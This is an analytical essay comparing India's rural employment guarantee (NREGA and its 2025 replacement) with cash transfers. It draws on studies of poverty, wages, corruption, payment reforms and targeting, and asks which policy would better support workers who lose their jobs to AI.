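People can easily be wrong about what work they would otherwise have done, but participants' answers seem reasonable. In May 2009, they said they had given up casual work paying an average of Rs 67 a day, close to the Rs 71 that casual workers in the same villages were earning. Two villagers might have had the same job in mind, which would exaggerate the loss. But Murgai and colleagues assigned no value to time taken from housework or the family farm, which made the scheme look better.

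To estimate poverty without NREGA, they subtracted each household's NREGA wages, w, from its consumption, y, and added back its forgone earnings, f. They then added c, an equal share of everything the state had spent on the scheme. Consumption with a basic income was therefore

y − w + f + c

They also tried dividing the money among holders of the ration cards that Indian states gave to families classed as poor. The table shows the share of Bihar's rural population in poverty under each policy.

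| | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| No programme | 51.4% | 42.3% |
| NREGA | 50.0% | 41.8% |
| Equal cash for everyone | 49.5% | 39.1% |
| Equal cash, with 10 per cent lost | 49.7% | 39.6% |
| Cash for ration-card holders | 49.8% | 40.0% |

Cash did slightly better than NREGA in 2009 and clearly better in 2010. The 2009 difference is too small to be conclusive, and Murgai and colleagues accept that leakage much above 10 per cent could put NREGA ahead. Paying only people with ration cards did no better than paying everyone, because so many of the cards belonged to families who were not poor.

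The gap in the 2009 poverty rate is smaller than in the Rs 100 example because the rate counts only people who cross the poverty line. NREGA gave a few households relatively large sums, which could lift a family above the line. Equal cash transfers gave many households small sums, and most stayed on the same side of it.

Forgone earnings explain only part of cash's estimated advantage over NREGA. If participants had given up no other earnings, NREGA would have cut poverty by 1.7 percentage points in 2009 instead of 1.4, and by 1.4 points in 2010 instead of 0.5. The estimates for cash were 1.9 and 3.2 points, so cash would probably still have reduced poverty more in 2010. The gap also depends on NREGA's non-wage costs and on the assumption that the finished projects had no value.

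### The missing 13 points

Both policies achieved little in Bihar because the budget was small. In the first year, the state spent about Rs 858 per rural household, or roughly Rs 170 per person in a family of five. The poverty line was almost Rs 7,000 per person.

The extra earnings from India's rural job guarantee cut Bihar's rural poverty rate by about 1 percentage point. Ravallion's *MNREGA* describes an estimate, which he made with colleagues at the World Bank, that the scheme would have cut the rate by at least 14 points under ideal conditions, from 50 to 36 per cent. Jean Drèze, a supporter of the scheme, predicted in 2004 that guaranteed work would lift most poor rural households over the poverty line.

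Ravallion (2019), in *Is a Decentralized Right-to-Work Policy Feasible?*, attributes the shortfall mainly to the rationing of work, and partly to late pay, forgone earnings and the cost of running the scheme. In the Bihar survey, only a third of the people who wanted NREGA work got any. The World Bank also describes unmet demand as the most important cause that policy could change.

Supporters of guaranteed work can fairly reply that Bihar failed to honour the guarantee. But the full scheme, which is estimated to cut poverty by 14 points, would also have cost much more. At the time, 100 days of work at Rs 100 a day would have cost about Rs 16,000 per participating household, including materials and supervision. If half of Bihar's rural households had worked all 100 days, the average cost across all rural households would have been about Rs 8,000, more than nine times what the state spent.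 Cash on that scale would have removed a lot of poverty too. The 14-point estimate shows how much poverty reduction Bihar lost by running the scheme badly and on a small scale, but not that guaranteed work is better than cash.

NREGA also performed unusually poorly in Bihar. Nearly 60 per cent of poor people in Chhattisgarh took part in its projects, compared with barely 11 per cent in Bihar, according to The Financial Express' *World's largest anti-poverty scheme MGNREGA cut poverty* (2015).

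### Putting a price on unpleasant work

Most comparisons treat a rupee earned by digging in the sun as equal to a rupee received without working. Alik-Lagrange and Ravallion think this is inconsistent, because governments rely on the work being unpleasant to keep richer people away but then ignore that unpleasantness when they measure what poor people gain.

Alik-Lagrange and Ravallion therefore subtract a penalty for each day of casual manual labour:

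adjusted consumption = consumption − penalty × days of manual labour

Their main estimate sets the penalty at Rs 70 a day, the median wage for such work in Bihar.

Suppose a labourer works ten days for NREGA at Rs 100 a day and gives up four days on a neighbour's farm at Rs 90 a day. She earns an extra Rs 640 but does six more days of manual work. If we value the burden of that extra work at Rs 420, she is only Rs 220 better off. A cash transfer of Rs 640 would have made her better off by the full amount.

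The adjustment also counts anyone who already does manual labour as poorer, so NREGA appears to reach people in greater need. But in Bihar the smaller gain to each participant outweighs this. Without the penalty, NREGA wages reduce poverty by about as much as a basic income that divides the same sum equally among everyone, but with it they reduce poverty less. Alik-Lagrange and Ravallion count only the money spent on wages, so including materials and supervision would increase the basic income's advantage.

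The penalty of Rs 70 is hard to defend as a typical value because it equals the median wage. The paper assumes that an ordinary labourer is better off working an extra day for pay, so the penalty must be lower than her wage, and Rs 70 is at the limit of what is plausible. A penalty of Rs 35 would leave the labourer in the example with a gain of Rs 430.

They also did not ask labourers how much they disliked the work. They set the penalty by judgement, as a government might. In the Rohingya experiment, most workers were willing to continue without pay, which implies that some jobs should carry no penalty, though that job was much lighter than digging.

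### When higher wages count

Imbert found a more favourable result for public works when he compared NREGA with a transfer that would divide the same budget equally among all rural households. He included the rise in private wages that occurs when employers have to compete for workers.

He finds that cash reduces the poverty rate, the share of people below the poverty line, at least as much as NREGA does, but that NREGA does more to reduce the poverty gap, which measures how far below the line poor people are on average.

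For example, suppose the poverty line is Rs 60 a day. Asha has Rs 58 and Meena has Rs 30, so together they are Rs 32 short. A government with Rs 6 a day gives them Rs 3 each. Asha crosses the line, which halves the number of poor people, and the total shortfall falls to Rs 27.

If the government spends the Rs 6 on a worksite instead, Meena gains Rs 3 after costs and another Rs 5 because local farms raise their pay. Both women are still poor, so the poverty rate has not changed, but the shortfall has fallen to Rs 24. A government that cares most about the poorest should prefer this outcome.

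Meena's employer pays the extra Rs 5, so public works can bring the poor benefits beyond what the program's budget funds. At the top of Imbert's range, wage gains make up half of the total benefit to the poor. Poor households in the Rs 100 example would then gain Rs 44 instead of Rs 22, almost as much as the Rs 46 they gain from cash.

Murgai and colleagues left out wage gains because they doubted that NREGA had caused any in Bihar. Casual wages there rose between the two surveys, but so did other non-farm work, and labourers did not credit the scheme. NREGA gave workers little bargaining power because so few applicants got a place. Murgai's result is therefore compatible with Imbert's. Cash does better where officials ration the work heavily, and public works can match or beat it where most applicants get a job.

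The large wage gains in Andhra Pradesh came from fixing an existing public works scheme, so they don't measure what a rupee of ordinary spending on public works achieves and aren't grounds for ranking public works far ahead of cash transfers.

A fair comparison would also include how cash affects people who don't receive it directly. In Kenya, recipients' spending raised their neighbours' incomes. Imbert's comparison includes the higher wages from public works but not the extra business that cash brings to local shops. If it included both, cash might compare better on reducing the poverty gap, depending on how poor the shopkeepers and their workers were.

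### What the ponds and roads are worth

The ranking depends mainly on whether public works do anything for poor people besides paying participants. Murgai and colleagues assume they do not. Imbert counts higher wages as a benefit but leaves out the value of the finished projects and any skills workers learn.

In the Rs 100 example, poor households gain Rs 24 less from public works than from cash. If half the benefit of a project goes to poor people, the project must close this gap by producing Rs 48 of benefits for every Rs 100 spent. A pond that cost Rs 1 lakh would have to bring the village Rs 48,000 over its life, for instance Rs 6,000 in extra crops each year for eight years. If higher wages had already doubled the gain to the poor, Rs 4,000 would be enough.

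Ravallion thinks NREGA's reputation for building roads that wash away every monsoon is exaggerated. He cites Shilp Verma's field study of water projects, some of which brought lasting benefits. In Maharashtra, Sudha Narayanan and colleagues found that most of the projects on official lists existed, that local people were generally satisfied with them, and that many small farmers had benefited.

Neither study can show what an average project is worth, because Verma deliberately studied the best performers and Narayanan and colleagues chose the best-performing area in each district. In IDR's *Labour market effects of workfare programmes*, Imbert mentions other evidence that NREGA projects raised rural productivity. Comparing the policies, however, requires knowing how large the gains were, what they cost and who received them.

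How much an NREGA project reduces poverty depends heavily on who owns the land. Many projects are on private farms, and the poorest villagers often have no land. A well on a farmer's field might be an excellent investment but do little for the labourers who dug it, unless the farmer then hires more labour. The state could charge the farmer for the well and spend the money on poor people, but Ravallion has not heard of this happening.

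Governments also face a trade-off between paying wages and building things that last. A concrete drain requires cement, a mason and an engineer, which leaves less money for labourers. A machine could dig many of the ponds more cheaply, so if a government mainly wants ponds, it should hire an excavator and give the savings to the poor. A project counts in favour of public works only to the extent that it is worth more than what the same money could achieve through machinery and cash transfers.

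Better evidence would not be very hard to collect. Researchers could draw a random sample of projects from village councils' lists, then compare harvests, water levels and farm wages around finished projects with those around similar projects not yet built. If the typical project brought the poor more than Rs 24 for every Rs 100 spent, public works would beat cash in Bihar even without any wage gains. If most of the benefit went to landowners, or the ponds silted up after two years, Murgai and colleagues' result would still hold.

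### The same sums for people displaced by AI

Someone who has just lost an office job has no earnings to give up, so participants like her would gain Rs 56 rather than Rs 35 in the Rs 100 example. But all of the manual labour would be additional for her, so if she dislikes it, Alik-Lagrange and Ravallion's penalty would apply in full.

The Bihar studies measure only poverty, so they are a poor guide to how well either policy would protect a programmer whose household income falls from Rs 1 lakh a month to Rs 30,000. She may have to take her children out of school and sell her flat, yet never fall below the poverty line. Helping her would not improve any of the measures that Murgai and Imbert use.

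Layoffs would also raise the cost of a job guarantee but not of a basic income. At the wages and costs used earlier, each additional household that worked 125 days would cost the government about Rs 68,000 a year, so ten million of them would add 0.2 per cent of GDP. A basic income would give these households nothing extra. To match the guaranteed wages for a family of four, it would have to pay every Indian about Rs 10,200 a year, which would cost about 4 per cent of GDP. If officials could identify the ten million households, giving only them the same sum in cash would cost about 0.1 per cent.

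## What each policy demands of the state

No Indian ministry has a list of households that have lost an income to AI, so the government could not send money only to them. A job guarantee needs no such list, because people ask for work themselves. But officials then have to find them something to do, check that they did it and pay each person the right amount.

### Two chains of tasks

In Andhra Pradesh around 2010, a field assistant at each NREGA worksite recorded on muster rolls who came and how much work they did. Clerks at the sub-district office typed up the rolls, and the state then released the wages. The money passed through the district and sub-district offices to workers' post office accounts, and workers travelled to a branch to withdraw it. Many workers who could not read left their passbooks with the field assistant, who collected the cash for them.

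The same state paid cash pensions to over six million people, mostly elderly, widowed or disabled. In the first week of each month, a village officer usually paid the same people the same sum, Rs 200 for most. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, contrast this with NREGA, where about 65 per cent of the rural population had job cards and the government had to work out every week whom to pay and how much.

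| Task | Job guarantee | Cash transfer | Common failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Issue job cards to households | Register each person, and estimate incomes if payments are targeted | Invented names; missing poor people |
| Requests | Record and date each application | None for a universal payment | Officials write nothing down |
| Projects | Choose sites, draw up plans, buy materials | None | Too few engineers |
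| Supervision | Record attendance and measure the work | None | False attendance; unfair measurement |
| Payment | Calculate each worker's wage | Send a fixed sum | Delay, theft, failed identity checks |
| Complaints | Settle disputes over work, wages and allowances | Correct missing payments and wrongful exclusions | People do not know their rights |

The extra steps give officials more chances to steal. In the parts of Andhra Pradesh that still used the old payment system in 2012, about 31 per cent of NREGA wages did not reach workers, compared with 6 per cent of pension money. The comparison is imperfect because it does not count pensions paid to ineligible people. But the same state ran both programmes at the same time, so the general quality of government cannot explain the gap.

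Projects also need skilled staff. In *Does India's Employment Guarantee Scheme Guarantee Employment?* (2012), Dutta, Murgai and colleagues identify junior engineers, who estimate costs and draw up plans, as the scarcest. Andhra Pradesh needed fewer of them because it had computerised templates for common projects, but most other states were short of staff. Some states also fail to pay the staff they have. In August 2026 the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported that village employment assistants in Himachal Pradesh had gone four months without a salary.

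### How many people officials turned away

India's National Sample Survey asked rural households in 2009-10 whether they had worked for NREGA, or had sought work and not got it. About 45 per cent wanted work, and 44 per cent of those got none. The share turned away was 25 per cent in Andhra Pradesh and 79 per cent in Bihar, according to Ravallion. These figures understate unmet demand, because a household that wanted 100 days and got ten counted as having received work.

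Rationing was usually worse where people needed the work more. Dutta and colleagues found that where a state's rural poverty rate was 10 percentage points higher, about 6 more households in every 100 wanted work, but about 4 more went without it. Poorer states therefore employed hardly any more of their people than richer ones. Dutta and colleagues suggest this is because poorer states have less money for their share of the costs and weaker administrations, and their poor residents have less influence over officials. But poverty does not make rationing inevitable, since Chhattisgarh was about as poor as Bihar and employed far more of its people.

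Official records for the same year show almost no rationing, partly because recording a request could oblige the state to pay an unemployment allowance. Many villages also had no working system for recording applications. Some people never applied because they expected a refusal or did not know they had a right to work.

Telling people about their rights does not by itself get them work. *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2022) cites an awareness campaign in rural Bihar that made more people want NREGA work but did not increase the number who got it.

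### Why an official might refuse free labour

A shortage of central funds is an obvious cause of job rationing, and the 2025 Act could make it worse by capping central spending. But Ravallion shows in an appendix that officials might turn people away even if the central government paid the wages of everyone who asked for work.

Each worker costs the local official something, such as time spent on paperwork and on organising a site. Call this c. If D people want work and the official employs E of them, D − E go without. They may protest or complain to the official's superiors, which costs the official p(D − E). Ravallion assumes that this penalty rises faster as more people go without. The official chooses E to minimise

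c × E + p(D − E)

The official keeps hiring until one more worker would cost as much as turning that person away:

p′(D − E) = c

For example, suppose each worker costs the official Rs 40. Turning away one person causes Rs 1 of trouble, a second adds Rs 2, a third adds Rs 3, and so on. The official turns away about 40 people, because each further refusal would add more than Rs 40 of trouble. So 60 people get work if 100 want it, and 160 get work if 200 want it. The official would employ everyone only if refusing even one person caused more than Rs 40 of trouble.

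In this model, a state can reduce rationing by making workers easier to organise, such as by providing ready-made project plans, or by making officials face greater consequences for turning workers away. Ravallion suggests open village meetings where people can raise complaints, and procedures that require someone to respond.

The model also implies that once a scheme is running, it should meet most additional demand. Ravallion finds some support for this by comparing states. On average, NREGA employed almost nobody until about 17 per cent of rural households wanted work, and beyond that it employed about 91 of every 100 additional households that wanted it. But people may be more likely to say they want work where they have seen neighbours get it. Good administration would then increase both demand and employment, and the pattern would be weak evidence of how Bihar would cope with a sudden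 rush of applicants.

### How fighting corruption could reduce the work on offer

A dishonest official has a reason to hire more people. If the official takes an illegal cut of r from each worker's wages, every additional worker brings in more money. But stealing on a larger scale means paying off more people and running a greater risk of punishment. With C(E) as the expected cost of this, the official now maximises

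(r − c) × E − C(E) − p(D − E)

Suppose 100 people want work, the official takes a cut of Rs 20 per worker, and other costs are as before. With 60 people already at work, employing one more adds Rs 40 in organising costs and Rs 20 to the expected cost of corruption. The official gains Rs 20 from the cut and avoids Rs 40 of trouble, which only just covers these costs, so hiring stops at 60 people.

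The state now sends more auditors, which doubles the official's cost of corruption at every level of employment. If this cost rises in proportion to the number already employed, the official cuts employment from 60 to 48 because stealing has become riskier. If the state also simplified the paperwork, so that each worker cost the official Rs 20 instead of Rs 40, employment would return to 60. Ravallion uses this kind of offsetting effect to explain an early finding from Bihar that a reform reduced corruption but created little extra work.

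An official in this position would also prefer workers who are unlikely to complain. This could explain why officials in Bihar tended to favour people from poor groups when they rationed work, even if they had no wish to reduce poverty.

### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

The effect of stricter checks depends on how officials steal. Officials who take a cut of workers' wages need people to work, while those who claim wages for work nobody did might have to provide real jobs if checks were stricter.

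This second effect seems to have been the larger one in Andhra Pradesh. In the reform that also raised private wages, the state gave NREGA workers and pensioners smartcards holding their fingerprints. Banks hired local women to pay people in their own villages. A worker with a card put it into a small machine and scanned a finger, and the machine printed a receipt once the fingerprint matched.

The state randomly chose 112 sub-districts to start early and made 45 others wait. Muralidharan and colleagues compared the two groups by surveying households after two years, when about half of payments in the early sub-districts went to people with cards.

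| NREGA outcome | Old system | Effect of smartcards |
|---|---|---|
| Time from finishing work to collecting pay | 34 days | 6 to 10 days shorter |
| Time spent collecting each payment | 112 minutes | 22 minutes shorter |
| Leakage | 30.7% | Fell to 18% |
| Households that worked for NREGA | 42% | Rose by 7 percentage points |

Government spending hardly changed, but workers received 24 per cent more. Leakage clearly fell, but the exact amount is uncertain because households with job cards had nearly two on average, and the researchers had to adjust for this. They estimate that the smartcards saved about $38.5 million of NREGA money a year from theft and cost $4 million. Pension leakage also fell by nearly half.

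The increase in jobs goes against Ravallion's prediction. Officials had often recorded work under the names of real people who had neither done it nor been paid. Once only someone with a matching fingerprint could collect the money, officials found it harder to pocket, so they apparently arranged more real work to match the hours they were claiming.

Wages arrived sooner in villages that switched to payment through the banks' agents, whether or not the worker had a fingerprint-linked card, while leakage fell only among people with cards. These comparisons were not randomized, but they suggest that a state could speed up payments without checking fingerprints.

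Faster pay did not end rationing. In areas still using the old payment system, fewer than 4 per cent of workers said they could get NREGA work whenever they wanted it, so even a relatively well-run state was far from honouring the guarantee. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* warns that other states may struggle to copy the reform, because Andhra Pradesh has an unusually capable administration and put a lot of political effort into it.

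### Bihar's payment experiment

Bihar tried changing how money reached the village councils. Under the old system, a council received an advance, spent it on wages and asked for more when it ran out. The request did not have to list any workers, and two higher levels of officials had to approve it. Refilling an account took three months on average. Under the new system, the council entered each worker's name and wage in a database, which triggered an automatic transfer to its account.

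From September 2012 to March 2013, the state ran the new system in 69 randomly chosen blocks (sub-districts) and kept the old one in 126. Together they had 33 million people. NREGA spending was 24 per cent lower in villages with the new system. But in a separate survey, villagers reported no less work or pay, and the councils had built as many projects, so the savings seem to have come mainly from reduced theft. Banerjee and colleagues also matched millions of names on job cards with a census and estimated that the reform reduced the number of invented workers by 5 per cent. The median wealth declared by local officials was later 14 per cent lower where the state had used the new system.

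Employment may have risen slightly, but only about 3 per cent of households did any NREGA work in those months, and the estimates are consistent with anything from no change to a rise of about 60 per cent. As in Andhra Pradesh, there is little sign that fighting corruption reduced the work on offer, though Bihar's officials were already offering so little that they had few jobs to cut.

Workers under the new system gained much less than those in Andhra Pradesh, because the government kept the money saved. Between September and December, they also waited 46 days longer for their pay than workers under the old system, who reported waiting about 70 days. Many councils had no computer or nobody who could use one, so officials had to travel to the block office to enter the names, and they often put off the trip. The bank then held small payment requests to process in batches.

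NREGA officials pressed the state to end the experiment, and it did so after seven months. The officials could cite falling spending and late wages as signs that the new system was ruining the programme, and no survey results were yet available to show otherwise. The findings later helped persuade the central government to adopt a similar system across India in 2015. Wage spending fell by 19 per cent in states that introduced it and stayed lower for several years. One of the researchers had helped design the Bihar reform as a senior state official, but the analysis uses several independent data sources that support the same conclusion.

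### Facial recognition and late wages under the 2025 Act

Paying the right person does not help if the attendance record is false. India's government records attendance at its worksites with a phone app, the National Mobile Monitoring System (NMMS). In October 2026 the rural development minister, Shivraj Singh Chouhan, launched a more secure version built with help from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, according to Odisha Diary's *Shri Shivraj Singh Chouhan Launches Enhanced NMMS App Version* (2026). The Hindi newspaper Dainik Jagran reported that the new version was meant to stop real workers from losing earnings to fake attendance.

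The NREGA Sangharsh Morcha, a coalition of workers' groups, argues that facial-recognition attendance itself makes workers lose wages. The coalition alleges that the technology was excluding people even before the 2025 Act took effect, according to *Rural workers' groups demand halt to VB-GRAMG Act rollout* (Nitnaware, 2026). It also said that officials were cutting back NREGA work and that the government still owed wages. The improved app came out after these complaints, and neither side has published counts of the false entries it stops and the real workers it rejects.

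The value of an app that checks work records depends on both how many false entries it catches and how many real ones it rejects. Suppose a district's records show 1,000 days of work at Rs 327 each, and 100 of them are false. An app that catches 80 of the false entries saves the government Rs 26,160. If it also rejects 2 per cent of the 900 real ones, workers lose Rs 5,886 in wages for work they have already done. A supervisor could record rejected workers by hand and let an auditor check the entries later, although a dishonest supervisor would use the same exception to add false names.

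An attendance app also does not speed up a payment that is stuck in an office. In October 2026 Karnataka's rural development minister ordered officials to send formal notices to 308 village development officers, 74 sub-district officers and 12 deputy secretaries over delays and negligence in paying wages under the 2025 Act, according to webindia123's *Karnataka Minister orders action over delay in employment guarantee wage payments* (2026). The order shows that at least one state was willing to hold individual officials responsible. But the notices will achieve little if a shortage of money or staff caused the delays.

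### How cash misses people

To pay cash, a government has to know who its residents are and where to send the money. Murgai and colleagues note that a basic income in India would need a new delivery system and some kind of personal register, so that nobody collected twice and larger households received more. Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, could provide much of this. It had issued more than 850 million numbers by June 2015.

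Targeting requires much more information, and officials often get it wrong. Ravallion cites research on several African countries, based on a hypothetical budget just large enough to lift every poor person to the poverty line. If officials had to estimate incomes from things like household size and possessions, even the best-designed payments would leave about three-quarters of the poverty in place. Targeting can also cause resentment when villagers see equally poor neighbours treated differently.

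Even people on the right list may fail an identity check. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) reports an experiment in Jharkhand, one of India's poorest states, covering areas with about 15 million beneficiaries. The state government had begun requiring people to prove their identity, usually with a fingerprint, to collect subsidised food. The check did not reduce leakage on its own, and people who had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10 per cent less. The state later used the electronic records to decide how much grain to send to shops. Theft then fell a lot, but so did the amount that genuine beneficiaries received.

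Jharkhand was handing out food, but a government paying cash would also have to decide what to do when someone fails an identity check. Andhra Pradesh had kept paying people who had no card or whose fingerprints did not match. This let some theft continue, but there was no sign that the new system left poor or vulnerable people worse off. The difference between the two states seems to have less to do with fingerprints than with how officials handled failed checks. A universal basic income would not remove this problem, because people entitled to the money could still be unable to collect it.

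### Togo's phone payments

Togo had no complete register of poor households when the pandemic struck. In April 2020 its government launched Novissi, a cash programme for informal workers who had lost income. People applied by dialling a short code on an ordinary mobile phone. The government checked their details against the voter register, which included occupations and home areas, and paid them through mobile money.

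To extend the programme to poor rural areas, researchers surveyed several thousand people by phone about their living standards and trained software to find links between the answers and patterns of phone use. The software then estimated how poor other subscribers were from their phone records, and the programme paid those who seemed poorest. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid*, found that this method excluded 4 to 21 per cent fewer eligible people than choosing recipients by area alone. It excluded 9 to 35 per cent more eligible people than methods that rely on a full register of households, which Togo did not have.

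The method was a reasonable substitute for data Togo lacked, but it misses people without phones and is better at identifying long-term poverty than sudden job loss. A call-centre agent who lost her job last week would still have the phone history of someone with a salary. Paying everyone in an affected occupation, as Novissi did at first, might reach her sooner, but only if an official list recorded her occupation correctly.

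### Which could grow fastest after a wave of layoffs

India's job guarantee was able to expand quickly during the pandemic in 2020 because villages already had job cards, worksites and officials who knew the procedures. A new guarantee in India's cities would start with none of these, so the state would have to register people, hire supervisors and plan projects before a laid-off office worker could start work.

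Even where a guarantee exists, the first wages can take a long time to arrive. If an applicant in Andhra Pradesh had waited the full 15 days the law allowed for a job, worked for a week and then waited the average 34 days for her pay, she would have gone eight weeks without money from the scheme. With Bihar's 70-day delay, she would have waited three months. These figures are from 2012, and most states have changed their payment systems since, but the notices in Karnataka suggest that late wages remain a problem.

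A government can expand cash transfers faster than a job guarantee if it already has a working list of recipients. It can double everyone's payment by changing one number, whereas under a job guarantee it has to organise every additional day of work. Building the payment system takes much longer. Andhra Pradesh began its smartcard project in 2006, and six years later only about half of payments in the areas where the experiment introduced cards first went to people who had them. The Philippines took five years to move 40 per cent of payments in a cash programme to a new system. Togo was faster because it could use phones, mobile money and a voter register that already existed.

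Job cards would be a tempting but unreliable list of recipients for emergency cash. In the Andhra Pradesh study districts, households with job cards had almost two on average, so a payment of Rs 1,000 per card would have given them about Rs 1,900 each. Some payments would also have been made in the names of people who did not exist. A government would first have to match the cards to real people, preferably before layoffs began.

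NREGA's unemployment allowance was already a way to pay cash quickly to people who asked for work, but states rarely paid it. If the central government covered the cost, officials would have less reason to hide requests for work, and a laid-off worker could have some income while she waited for a job. But officials would also have less reason to find her one, so the central government would need to make providing work cheaper for a state than leaving people on the allowance.

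## Which policy survives changes of government

A call-centre agent who loses her job to AI may need support for longer than the government that promised it stays in office. Even if the law stays in force, prices can rise until a payment buys very little, and officials can stop offering work or drop people from the list. Judging whether a policy has survived therefore means checking separately whether the law is still in force, what the payment buys, and whether people can still get the work or the money.

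If a programme reaches a share a of eligible households and pays each of them T a year, and P is the price level compared with when it began, its average real value per eligible household is

a × T / P

Suppose a programme pays 60 per cent of households Rs 12,000 each, an average of Rs 7,200 across all households. If prices then rise by half while the payment stays the same, and coverage falls to 40 per cent, the average drops to Rs 3,200 at the original prices, without any change in the law.

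### How NREGA shrank before its repeal

NREGA lasted twelve years after the Congress-led government that created it lost power. Narendra Modi, whose Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) took power in 2014, mocked the scheme in Parliament as a monument to Congress's failures, but he kept it. The number of person-days (days of work by one person) it provided fell by a quarter in 2014-15 and later recovered. In 2020 Modi's government expanded the scheme to help people through the pandemic.

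The daily wage roughly held its real value because the government raised it each year in line with a price index for farm labourers. Access to work was the weak point because the finance ministry limited the budget, which was supposed to depend on how many people asked for work. In 2025 the ministry capped spending between April and September at 60 per cent of the year's budget.

Households that got work in 2025-26 received an average of 43 days, the fewest in a decade, according to The Pioneer's *Average MGNREGS workdays fell to 43 in FY26, lowest in decade* (2026). The average had never been above 52. LibTech India, a group of engineers and social scientists who track the scheme, found in *Declining Employment and Earnings Under MGNREGA in FY 2025–26* (2026) that person-days fell by 21.5 per cent that year across the larger states. It also found that average daily pay rose from Rs 253 to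 Rs 267, but the average household earned about Rs 1,200 less because it worked fewer days. The group blames tight budgets, uneven administration and stricter identity checks for the decline in work, but its data cannot show how much each contributed.

### No work in West Bengal

In March 2022 the central government stopped sending NREGA money to West Bengal, alleging misuse. The law allowed it to withhold funds in such cases. The Trinamool Congress, a rival party that governed the state, called the decision political. Both accounts could be true, since misuse was common in other states that kept their funding.

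West Bengal's labourers kept their legal right to work but got no work. LibTech India recorded no person-days there in 2024-25 or 2025-26, and only about 9,000 of the state's 2.56 crore registered workers still counted as active. The Calcutta High Court ordered work to resume from 1 August 2025, and the Supreme Court upheld the order (LibTech India, 2025), but work had still not resumed by March 2026.

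Disputes between India's central and state governments can also delay cash transfers. In 2019 the central government began paying farmers Rs 6,000 a year, but West Bengal's farmers received nothing until 2021 because the state did not verify their claims. A universal payment would need less help from state governments, though someone would still have to confirm where people lived.

West Bengal has since adopted a scheme under the law that replaced NREGA, according to *India's Rural Jobs Plunge Under New Scheme* (Outlook India, 2026). The law lets the central government suspend funds over serious irregularities.

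### What the 2025 Act changed

Parliament passed the 2025 Act on 18 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. Its larger changes are to who pays, but it also raises the guarantee from 100 to 125 days of work a year for each rural household and keeps the unemployment allowance for applicants who get no work.

Most states must now cover 40 per cent of all costs. The central government pays 90 per cent in the Himalayan and north-eastern states, and the full cost in territories without a legislature. It also fixes each state's allocation in advance, using what it calls objective parameters. A state that spends more than its allocation must pay the excess itself.

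Suppose a day's work costs Rs 545, of which Rs 327 is the average announced wage and Rs 218 is materials. The table shows who pays.

| | NREGA | 2025 Act, within the allocation | 2025 Act, above the allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central government | Rs 490 | Rs 327 | Rs 0 |
| State government | Rs 55 | Rs 218 | Rs 545 |

PIB's *Viksit Bharat-G RAM G Act, 2025* (2026), a set of answers from the government's press office, confirms that the state also pays the whole unemployment allowance. The minimum rates haven't changed, so the allowance starts at about Rs 82 a day and later rises to Rs 164. Under NREGA, a state saved money by giving people work instead of the allowance. Now the allowance costs it less than work does, even within the allocation. A state does get a pond or a road for its Rs 218, and may want the goodwill of the people it employs. But it spends least when officials don't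 record requests for work, and many officials were already leaving requests unrecorded when work cost their state far less.

The Act also requires each state to halt work under the scheme for a total of 60 days a year during sowing and harvest. Households can still claim their 125 days in the other 305, so the pause need not reduce their total. But it removes their alternative to private work when farms most need labour. In the experiment by Breza and colleagues, hiring workers away from farms raised wages in busy months but not in slack ones. During the pause, a labourer offered a low harvest wage can no longer turn to public work, as they could under NREGA, and has to accept the wage or find another private employer.

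### Whether a capped guarantee is still a guarantee

The government argues that rural India no longer needs a scheme designed in 2005. PIB's *Viksit Bharat* (2025) puts poverty at 5.3 per cent in 2022-23, down from 27.1 per cent in 2011-12, and lists abuses under NREGA such as missing projects and machines doing work meant for labourers. States that pay more of the cost should have more reason to prevent waste, and fixed allocations should make budgets predictable. The ceiling on administrative spending rises from 6 to 9 per cent, which could pay for some of the engineers and clerks NREGA lacked.

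Critics reply that a government cannot promise work to everyone who asks and also fix its spending in advance. *Finance Matters* (2026), a newsletter from the public finance campaign group CFA, calls fixed allocations a way to cut spending "without ever announcing a cut". Subhash Chandra Garg, a former finance secretary, similarly argues in *VB-GRAM G Has Killed India's Watertight Job Guarantee Scheme. Data Proves it* (The Quint, 2026) that the central government stood behind the promise under NREGA but no longer does.

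Garg overstates how well the old promise worked. He takes the lack of lawsuits and the tiny sums states paid in unemployment allowance as proof that people got work, but the household surveys described earlier found that many people who wanted NREGA work got none. Few labourers can afford a lawyer, and a state owes no allowance on a request it never recorded.

But he is right that the states now carry more risk. The central government's contribution used to rise when a drought or a wave of layoffs led more people to ask the village council for work. It is now capped at the state's allocation, unless the central government grants extra help in a disaster. The state must pay for everyone beyond that, at a time when its own tax revenue may be falling. Indian states also face borrowing limits that the central government can relax for itself.

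The official budget would not fund the promised 125 days either. The government estimated a full year's cost at Rs 1,51,282 crore, including the states' share. If 60 per cent goes on wages at Rs 327 a day, that pays for about 278 crore person-days, or 52 days for each of the 5.35 crore households that worked in 2024-25. This is much the same as under NREGA. The rural development minister later said the central share covered only the nine months from July 2026 to March 2027, in which case the budget would fund more days of work per month.

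Some states may not spend even that much. Sinha, an analyst interviewed in Sangeetha G's *VB G RAM G* (2026), expects state spending on guaranteed work to quadruple to Rs 35,300 crore this year, and to rise between 5 and 24 times in some states, including West Bengal and Karnataka. If Rs 35,300 crore were 40 per cent of the total, the scheme would cost about Rs 88,000 crore, well short of the official estimate. The Wire (2026) reports that at least three states, two of them run by the BJP, have raised concerns about the burden.

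### The first results

The new scheme employed far fewer people in July 2026 than NREGA had a year earlier, but sources disagree on the size of the drop. The table compares their counts in crore person-days.

| Count | 2025 Act, 2026 | NREGA, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, official dashboard on 9 August | 7.67 | 15.33 | −50% |
| July, ministry's rounded figure | 9 | 15.33 | −41% |
| July, Garg's estimate | 7.16 | 25.23 | −72% |
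| 1 July to 24 September, against the whole quarter | 31.69 | about 36 | −7% a day |

Garg's base for July 2025 looks too high. He subtracted the total recorded by the end of June from the total at the end of July, so June work entered late would count as July work. LibTech India's later figures imply about 97 crore person-days for April to June 2025, not the 87.56 crore he used. Correcting for this leaves about 16 crore for July, close to the dashboard's figure.

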